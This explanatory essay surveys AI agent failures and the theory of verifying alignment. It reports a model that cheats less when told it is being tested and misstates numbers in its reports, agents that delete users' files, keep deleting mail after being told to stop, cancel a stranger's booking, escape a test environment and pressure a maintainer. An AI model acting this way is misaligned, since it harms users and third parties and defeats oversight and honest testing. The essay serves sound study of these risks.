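There is reason to be careful with these rates, however. In November 2026, a researcher who writes as peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated on only about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) then took one task on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added an opening sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1,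 only from 57% to 53%.

These results are tentative, as peralice stresses, because they come from a few days' work and the comparison uses a single task. The newer model cheated less than the older one even without the added sentence, which is somewhat encouraging for optimists. But the results also fit Baum's warning that a model may learn to follow rules mainly where it detects a test. The two Claude models tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test but were far apart on this one, so a model's rate depends heavily on which temptations the researchers choose.

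It was also hard to tell when Fable 5.2 had cheated. At first peralice thought an automatic grader was wrongly flagging the model for cheating, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had reported numbers that differed from those in its code, and that the difference affected what the code did.

How often a model cheats on a test is a proxy for how it behaves when nobody is testing it. If a developer trains a model until it never cheats on the test, the model may have stopped cheating altogether, or only where a grader would notice. Its score would be the same in either case.

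## What goes wrong when AI agents act on ordinary requests

Outside tests, most of what the public knows about agents' mistakes comes from users who lost something and wrote about it. These reports are less reliable than experiments, because the user is often the only witness and may know what happened only from the agent's explanation. But nobody designed the requests to make a model fail, so the reports can help show which of the four views explains the failures people encounter in everyday use.

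### False beliefs about the machine

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair some software for analysing old stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he told it to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of the 11 tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing changes.

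Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's working files. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files there. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. By the developer's count, the other 48,218 were live project files.

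The script also damaged the project's Git data. Git is a program that records earlier versions of a project, so developers normally use it to undo mistakes like this one. Its list of file names survived, but the contents did not, and the developer had no other current copy. The agent told him to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but by then the script had finished. This account comes from his own Reddit post, which has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

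The agent seems to have understood the request, including the instruction to leave the originals alone, but it mistook the 614 junctions for real folders. If they had been real folders, its script would have left the originals untouched. A careful programmer could have made the same mistake, since a junction looks just like a folder.

A case from August is harder to excuse. A developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place. It tried to delete the misplaced copy with `rm -rf`, the same command as in the Bumblebee installer, but deleted the folder that held all the developer's own files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* suggests that the agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the folder `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`, and did not recognise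 the path.

According to the developer, the agent's whole apology was "Sorry, typo." If the article's explanation is right, the command had no typo but named the wrong folder. An unfamiliar path might confuse a person too, but most people would look inside a folder before deleting it. This account comes from another Reddit user, and the explanation is the reporter's inference.

### A lost instruction

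Summer Yue works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026 she gave an agent access to her email through OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a home computer, and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. It started deleting messages without asking. She wrote that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", according to Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), which reports that she lost her entire inbox. 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* reports that the agent deleted or archived hundreds of messages and continued after she ordered it to stop.

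Yue had tried the same setup on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She said that in the real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the surrounding software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out "ask first", the model continues the job without that restriction. A real inbox would reach the limit much sooner than a small test inbox, which could explain why the problem didn't appear in testing.

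People forget instructions too, but having a lot of mail to read would be unlikely to make a human assistant forget the one condition attached to a job, and the assistant would almost certainly stop when told to.

### Slips in commands

Some agents have made the kind of mistake that Martin Juhl made. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a routine clean-up in which Claude wrote and ran this command:

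`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are project folders, and the last, `~/`, is the shell's shorthand for the user's home folder. The developer lost years of project files, family photos and the computer's stored passwords, so even Claude Code could no longer log in. Docker benefits from such stories because it sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, but anyone who knows the shell can confirm that the command would delete these files. A careful human could have typed it too, as Juhl's extra space shows.

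In another August case, the developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he asked Claude Fable for a script to give each agent its own folder there and empty it afterwards. Fable started a second copy of itself to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and passed it to older models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8, which ran a safety test on the real machine. The test deleted 700 GB, including a week's work.

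According to the article, the cause was a "variable collision", which usually means that two parts of a program used the same name for different things. Human programmers make this mistake too, but a careful one would have tested a deletion script on folders of worthless files first.

### A goal pursued too far

A man named Andrew asked an agent to book him into a gym class and was fourth on the waiting list. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, then told Andrew that he had moved up to third. Schneier (2026) quotes the message in *AI Genie in the Wild*.

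This is overreach. The agent misjudged what the request allowed. It made no slip and had no false belief about the booking system, which it understood well enough to find a security hole. Few people who want to move up a waiting list would remove a stranger just to find out whether they could, or report it cheerfully afterwards.

### Professor Baude's notes

Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in November 2026 to update the page numbers in his constitutional law notes. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. Baude came back from lunch to a message admitting the mistake, and he later posted the conversation on X. He recovered everything through Dropbox, an online storage service.

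Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the model's apology, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". This does not identify a cause, because carelessness could mean a wrong path, a slip in a command or a clean-up that went too far. The record of the commands the model ran is better evidence than its explanation, which it wrote afterwards and which can be wrong. A human assistant would have been much less likely to lose the notes, because a person would open each file and type the new page numbers, with few opportunities to delete a folder.

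### Which view fits these failures

Incomplete instructions explain surprisingly little of this damage. Yue had told her agent to ask first, and the developer with the mirror had told his to leave the originals alone. Baude probably did not tell Claude to keep his notes, but hardly anyone would think that renumbering pages might include deleting notes. Only Andrew's request left out something important that an agent might plausibly not have assumed.

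A lack of common sense better explains some cases. Claude could almost certainly have explained what a junction is if the developer had asked, but it failed to use that knowledge when it wrote the script, much like the models in the car wash experiments.

People's expectations also played a part. Ten successful repairs and several weeks with a test inbox turned out to be much weaker evidence that an agent could be trusted with the next job than they would be for a person. Yue called her own trust a "rookie mistake".

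Those who think machines can learn what people mean would reply that developers can train agents to check paths and remember instructions, and they may well be right. But their other remedy, having agents ask the user, would have done little to stop the agent that was confident it was deleting an old copy, because agents ask only when they are uncertain.

Several of these failures were ordinary errors of fact or typing, of a kind that system administrators made long before there were agents. Agents take many more steps, however, and take them quickly. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer whom Goldman interviewed, said that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of completing all 20 without one is

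0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete 20 steps without an error 98% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. This calculation understates how often agents succeed at most work, because they notice and repair many of their own errors. It is more realistic for deletions, which an agent often cannot undo.

### The Genie coefficient

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a way to measure such behaviour in their essay about a friend who fetches coffee, which first appeared in *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2026 and then on Schneier on Security. Their "Genie coefficient" would measure how far an AI system's actions are from what its user asked for. It is named after the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how far incomes are from perfect equality. Schneier and Raghavan describe how to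 test for this but give no formula.

It distinguishes two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie does the wrong thing by taking a request too literally. It is named after the god who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold, which included his food. Asked to deal with spam calls, this genie might change the user's phone number. A golem genie does what the user wanted but harms other people or things in the process. It is named after the golem of Prague, a clay figure made to protect its community, which kept protecting it beyond reason. Asked for a concert ticket, this genie might pose as millions of buyers to improve the user's chances. The gym agent behaved like a golem, but a single task can show both faults.

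The criterion for either kind is whether the system did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Courts apply a similar standard to people, and Schneier and Raghavan accept that applying it takes human judgment. They want to score a model together with its harness, because the harness determines which tools an agent has and how freely it can use them. A good test would offer tempting shortcuts in an isolated copy of a real system, include some tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and weight each failure by the harm it would cause.

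A model could get a perfect score on such a test by doing nothing. Suppose one model completes 90 of 100 tasks and oversteps in three of them, while another refuses all 100. The second scores higher because it never oversteps. A model that kept asking questions and never started work would also get a perfect score. Schneier and Raghavan therefore say that nobody should measure genie behaviour in isolation. The original car wash question had a similar weakness, since a model could pass it just by being habitually cautious.

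The definition excludes plain failure. A system that returns the second quarter's figures when the user wanted the third quarter's is not a genie, and neither is one that an outsider has tricked. The September deletion probably would not count either, since the agent was wrong about some links. But *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) lists, alongside the gym case, an agent that deleted a company's database in April while trying to work around a problem in a routine task. The boundary is therefore unclear, and a low Genie coefficient would not guarantee that a user's files were safe.

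*Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) claimed that no major benchmark measures whether AI does what people mean. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) points out that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. The iPhone test of hidden requirements, for example, came out months before the essay. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, doubted that anyone could safely run tests that tempt agents to misbehave, because OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Schneier expects agents to improve, as they have at resisting outsiders' tricks, and wants the essay's measure mainly to track their progress.

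People also disagree about who is to blame. The Genie coefficient essay argues that users should answer for the plain meaning of their requests, and that anything beyond it is the AI system's misbehaviour. Another reader, Chris Heinz, replied that a company that knowingly builds a bridge with bad steel cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not intend the collapse. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), Schneier complains that headlines about AI "going rogue" take responsibility away from the people who gave the prompt, who often work for the AI companies. Heinz's comparison assumes that the builder knows how often the steel fails, but someone who gives an agent a folder of notes seldom knows how often the agent will fail.

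### How often agents overstep

News reports cannot show how often agents cause serious losses, because they do not count the tasks that went well. Suppose people give agents ten million tasks a week and one in a million ends in a serious loss. That makes ten losses a week, enough for regular news stories, although the typical user would never suffer one. If the rate were one in a thousand, there would be 10,000 a week, but newspapers would still report only a few. Successes rarely make the news, though Goldman's article describes an agent that arranged by email for a cleaner to collect some clothes and then checked a doorbell camera to confirm the collection.

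Britain's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge, a very different kind of task from an ordinary request, 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs (8%), an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations on the live internet, according to *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off, took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

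The 8% is an average over models that behaved very differently, so it does not describe any one of them. The agents were also trying to solve a hacking problem, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when someone asks an agent to renumber pages.

Gray Swan's figures for cheating are closer to everyday use, because its agents had ordinary jobs. But an agent that mistook a link for a folder should not count as cheating. Neither test measures how likely an agent is to delete Baude's notes by accident.

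### Limiting the damage

A backup protects people only if the agent cannot damage or delete it. Baude and the developer with the mirror both lost files they needed, but only Baude had a recent copy elsewhere. The developer's Git history was inside the project folder, so the script that deleted his files also damaged the history. In the April case, the agent deleted the company's backups along with its database.

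Permissions can prevent some losses because they apply even when the model is wrong. If Windows had let the agent read the original files but not change them, its script would have failed when it tried to delete the first one. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits which files its commands can touch, but Antipov reports that it does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux. In the gym case, the missing restriction was in the booking system, which should have blocked Andrew's agent from cancelling someone else's place.

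Tight permissions also make agents less useful. According to Schneier on Security, the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application, and found that it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool and started a local web server. He hadn't asked for any of this, but Fable found the bug. An agent that needed permission for each of those steps would have been safer, but Willison would have had to stay at his desk to approve them.

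A confirmation step is more dependable if ordinary software enforces it. Yue's confirmation step was only a sentence in the model's instructions, and it stopped working when the model lost that sentence. If the email program had required her to click a button before it deleted anything, losing the sentence would have done no harm.

Even an enforced confirmation shows the user only the agent's own description of what it is about to do, which can be wrong. If Claude Code had asked whether to delete the old mirror, the developer would have said yes, because he wanted it deleted. A list of the files the script was about to delete would have helped more, because it would have contained 55,550 names for a mirror of 7,332 files, and either he or the agent might have noticed the mismatch.

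An agent that misunderstands one request in a hundred will still do so when there is a good backup, but its mistakes will do less damage. This is a large improvement for files, but it doesn't help the person who lost first place on the gym's waiting list.

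## Do mathematical proofs show that the gap cannot be closed?

Backups and permissions limit the damage from a mistake, but most people would rather know in advance that a system will do what they want. Several recent papers argue that nobody can be certain of this, and some present it as a mathematical fact. Much of the mathematics goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can always answer some kinds of questions about other programs.

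### The halting problem

Some programs finish and stop, while others run forever, usually because of a mistake. Running a program doesn't reliably show whether it will stop, because one that is still going after a week might stop a minute later. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can get this right in every case.

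To see why, suppose someone has written a program called Predictor that can. Another programmer uses it to write Contrary, which reads the text of any program and works as follows:

1. Contrary asks Predictor whether the program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If Predictor answers that it would stop, Contrary runs for ever.
3. If Predictor answers that it would run for ever, Contrary stops.

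The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. Contrary runs for ever if Predictor answers that it will stop, and stops if Predictor answers that it will run for ever. Predictor is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Predictor to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up his own book and does the opposite.

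### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do. One such question is whether a program ever deletes `/usr`. Some programs do and some don't, and the answer depends on the program's behaviour, not on how its code is written. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer a question of this kind correctly for every program.

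The proof shows that a perfect checker for deletions would also solve the halting problem. Suppose someone wants to know whether program P stops. She writes a new program that first simulates P, without letting it touch any real files, and then deletes `/usr`. The new program deletes `/usr` if P stops, and never reaches the deletion if P runs for ever. Without running the new program, she gives it to the checker and learns from the answer whether P stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The same argument works for other precisely defined kinds of behaviour.

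### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem prevents anyone from proving things about a particular program. As Melo and colleagues stress, the theorems are about arbitrary programs. It is easy to see that a two-line program that prints "Hello" and stops will never delete `/usr`, and that the Bumblebee installer would. A checker can also avoid all mistakes if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Rice's theorem then implies only that it must give this answer for some programs, which their authors can often rewrite in a form that is easier to check.

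A real computer has limited memory, so in principle someone could get round both theorems by checking every state it can be in. In practice, there are too many states to check. A memory of 34 bytes, enough for 34 letters, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Researchers who apply these theorems to AI usually ask whether a system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for example, defines a "universal alignment verifier" as an algorithm that can decide, for any program, whether it is aligned. A program that misbehaves on even one input counts as unaligned. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier. But a company releasing one system only has to check that system, and can design it to be easier to check.

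A system can also behave well without anyone being able to prove it. Most bookkeepers never steal, even though no employer can prove that a new one won't.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins by arguing that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers train AI systems because nobody can list all the rules of good behaviour. But Yao argues that to learn a rule, a system needs examples showing where it applies in every kind of situation, and only someone who already had the full list could supply them. This overstates what a system needs. Learning is useful because a system can generalise from incomplete examples, and raters can reject a bad answer without knowing which rule it breaks. The system may still generalise wrongly, so the argument shows that failure is possible, but not that it is inevitable.

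Yao also proves that for any finite set of tests, some unsafe system passes them all. Because the tests are finite, they always leave out some input, and a system could behave safely on every other input but disastrously on that one. For instance, an agent might pass a million tests but delete every file when a user asks it to rename a folder "zebra-7041".

This proof is correct, but it shows only that such a system could exist. A developer can estimate how likely failure is by testing the system on requests drawn at random from real use. The table gives the chance that a system with a given failure rate passes every test.

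| How often the system fails | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance of passing 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

A million successes would be excellent evidence against frequent failures but almost no evidence against very rare ones. Rare failures still matter if a system makes enough decisions. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with a failure rate of one in a billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. The table also assumes that the system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it, an assumption that peralice's experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 gives some reason to doubt.

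Another of Yao's proofs concerns the time it takes to check a system. The system in the proof has *m* yes-or-no inputs and acts safely exactly when a certain logical formula about them is true. It is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2*ᵐ* combinations of inputs. A bad combination is easy to confirm once found, but nobody knows a method that always rules one out quickly. Computer scientists call such problems coNP-complete.

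That result is about the hardest formulas, and developers do not have to build systems that contain them. Yao replies that a capable system with the wrong goal would seek out rare cases by itself. This is a good reason to fear such a system, but it does not mean that every system is hard to check.

The proof also covers only checkers that have to detect failure rates below 1 in 2*ᵐ*, where *m* is the number of inputs. With 30 inputs, that is about one in a billion, roughly the standard Yao thinks society will demand of powerful systems. With more inputs, the proof applies only to stricter standards, and with fewer, a computer can try every combination. The proof therefore does not establish Yao's claim that the result covers the one-in-a-billion standard for any sufficiently complex system.

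The paper's boldest claim is that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training would practically never find one. Yao measures safety by a margin, roughly how far a system stays from unsafe behaviour, and argues that a small change to the weights can always push a safe system below the required margin. But the proof also assumes that the margin changes gradually, so if the required margin is 1 and a system has a margin of 2, every system close enough to it has a margin above 1. Together, these systems take up some volume. Even among 50,000 simple systems chosen at random in Yao's own simulation, 0.372% met the safety threshold, and developers do not choose weights at random.

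The paper's summary calls alignment a logical contradiction, but its discussion describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility", which fits the proofs better.

### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a revised version of a paper from 2025, relies on philosophy more than mathematics. The argument has three premises:

- Facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to want. Someone may pick one answer over another out of deep conviction or on a whim, and the record of the choice looks the same.
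- Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale, so no single score can rank every outcome correctly.
- AI systems change the world they work in, so values that someone wrote down earlier stop fitting.

To illustrate the third premise, Spizzirri imagines developers who train a system to be transparent, which they define as explaining its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answers. It still meets the original definition, but the developers would no longer call it transparent.

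Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem runs into one of the others. For example, collecting more data about people's choices does not help if those choices express conflicting values. Spizzirri concludes that a fixed specification of human values is not enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent. The argument does not apply to specifications that people keep revising, and Spizzirri accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools under supervision. Spizzirri explicitly does not claim to have proved that current methods cannot work.

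Philosophers still dispute the first two premises, and most everyday requests do not depend on them. For example, Claude did not need to rank liberty against equality to renumber Professor Baude's pages. The third premise is the most useful here because it implies that any specification people write once and never update is likely to fail. Developers do update theirs, as Anthropic did with its constitution in January 2026, though a model may still follow an old version for months.

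### Neither solvable nor sufficient

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) makes three claims. One is that alignment has no fixed target, because people disagree, change their minds and may change them again under the influence of AI. Großmann also warns that unless someone specifies a person's intent before seeing the result, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards.

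The claim that alignment is not solvable relies partly on *No certificate for alignment*, a 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal. As Großmann summarises it, Agarwal considers the problem of deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input. For feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers once and stop, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable, which means no method can give the right answer in every case, by the kind of reasoning behind Rice's theorem. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify a system with unlimited possible inputs.

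These results are also about the worst case. Großmann says so, and accepts that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. Defenders of worst-case reasoning are right that a guarantee has to hold in rare cases too. But "not solvable" then means only that nobody can give a general guarantee, which is a much weaker claim than that every system will fail.

Some failures are close to unavoidable at scale, as Großmann argues. Even a tiny failure rate leads to many failures over millions of uses, as it does with agents that lose people's files, and one agent's mistake may spread to other agents. This argument doesn't rely on a theorem, because it assumes only that the failure rate stays above zero.

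Finally, Großmann claims that even aligned systems can harm society. For example, AI makes it easy to send a public office hundreds of comments or applications, and enough of them can overwhelm it. This is a serious problem, but better alignment with users would not prevent it, because each sender may have got exactly what they asked for.

### Programs too large to debug

In the 1988 article *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave a practical reason to doubt that anyone could fully check a program as complex as a mind. Cherniak imagined that Martians hand us the correct program for the human mind and asked whether we could tell that it was correct.

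He first estimated the program's size. He counted words, facts, memories, goals and the patterns people use to see, hear and move, and arrived at about three million items, many of them long. He thought the whole program would be at least 100 times larger than the software planned for the American missile defence system of the 1980s, expected to need about ten million lines. Studies at the time found about one bug in every 100 statements, even after proper testing, and corrections were more likely to contain errors than the original code. At that rate, a program of a billion statements would contain ten million bugs.

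Nobody could find all the errors by trying every case. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one combination of true and false statements in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the beginning of the universe, it could not have finished checking the combinations for just 138 independent statements. Cherniak thought a mathematical proof would not help much either, because a proof for so large a program would be too long for anyone to trust.

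Cherniak did not claim to have proved that anything is impossible. His argument applies only to very large programs that are as tangled as he expected the mind's to be, where a fault in one part can spread to many others. A large language model fits that description fairly well. The argument implies that such a system very likely has undetected faults, but some of them may be faults that nobody ever encounters.

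### Systems designed for checking

If developers cannot check an arbitrary system, they can build a different kind of system. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a small set of parts proved to behave correctly and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way without having to test an unknown one afterwards.

They also want every AI system to be certain to stop. A neural network without loops always stops, because it performs a fixed number of steps such as additions and multiplications. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle check all 2*ᴸ* possible inputs, but even at the length of a short request there are far too many to check in practice. An agent runs a model repeatedly in a loop, so it may never stop. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*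 (2024), proposes a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps.

Once a system is guaranteed to produce an output, a second program can check that output before it takes effect. If the checker rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default instead. For example, the checker for a file-handling agent might reject every command that deletes anything outside one folder, and the system would return "do nothing". The system as a whole then never produces an output the checker rejects, whatever the model inside it produces.

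Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping does not make a system safe. The Bumblebee installer, for example, deleted `/usr` and then stopped. The guarantee depends entirely on the judge, and they say that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. A judge that is too strict makes the system useless, while one that is too lenient approves things its writers forgot to forbid.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

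Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. For decades this took so much expert work that few projects tried it. The best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

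In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs with unusual inputs to make them crash. Claude turned the existing tests into specifications and then proved that the programs met them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed.

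Machine checking partly answers Cherniak's worry about long proofs. A proof checker goes through all 180 million lines, so people only have to trust the checker and understand the specification.

The proofs also avoid the limits of finite testing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover every input under 64 megabytes. An input of that size can contain about 500 million bits, so there are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. No set of tests could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, but one proof covers them all. Yao's theorem is about tests, so it does not apply to a proof.

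The specification for each of the 239 test programs required the program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. If one of them tests a library that unpacks compressed files, the proof guarantees that no file, however damaged or malicious, will crash the library. But a library that returned an empty file every time would meet the same specification. So would `rm` in the Bumblebee case, because it deleted `/usr` without crashing.

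Claude wrote a stronger proof for the Linux kernel code that handles zlib, a common compression format. According to OpenNET, the proof shows that the code follows RFC 1950, the published description of the format. That rules out a program that always returns an empty file, since the result has to match the format. RFC 1950 doesn't cover whether an application using the code should overwrite an older file with the same name, so the proof doesn't settle that. Somebody would have to notice the question and add a rule.

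Many serious faults involve such missing rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work, usually without any failure that an automated tool would detect. The gym's booking system had a logic bug that let Andrew's agent cancel a stranger's place, and this could have happened even if someone had proved that the system never crashed.

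A proof also depends on a model of the computer. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified version of Linux on a RISC-V processor, a type much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. But a week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a complete Linux program for x86. That proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the software that translated the source code.

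As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove is increasingly the difficult part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, written for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification work. They accept that language models doing this work find real bugs, but say that this does not yet establish whether a program is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but still does not feel confident on hearing that someone has verified a system.

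None of these proofs is about Claude's behaviour. Proving anything comparable about a large language model is far beyond current methods, but programmers can verify the ordinary software around it, such as a confirmation button in Summer Yue's email program. Even a proof that the program never deletes a message without a click on that button would not have stopped her agent from archiving the whole inbox, unless the programmer had also thought to include archiving in the specification.
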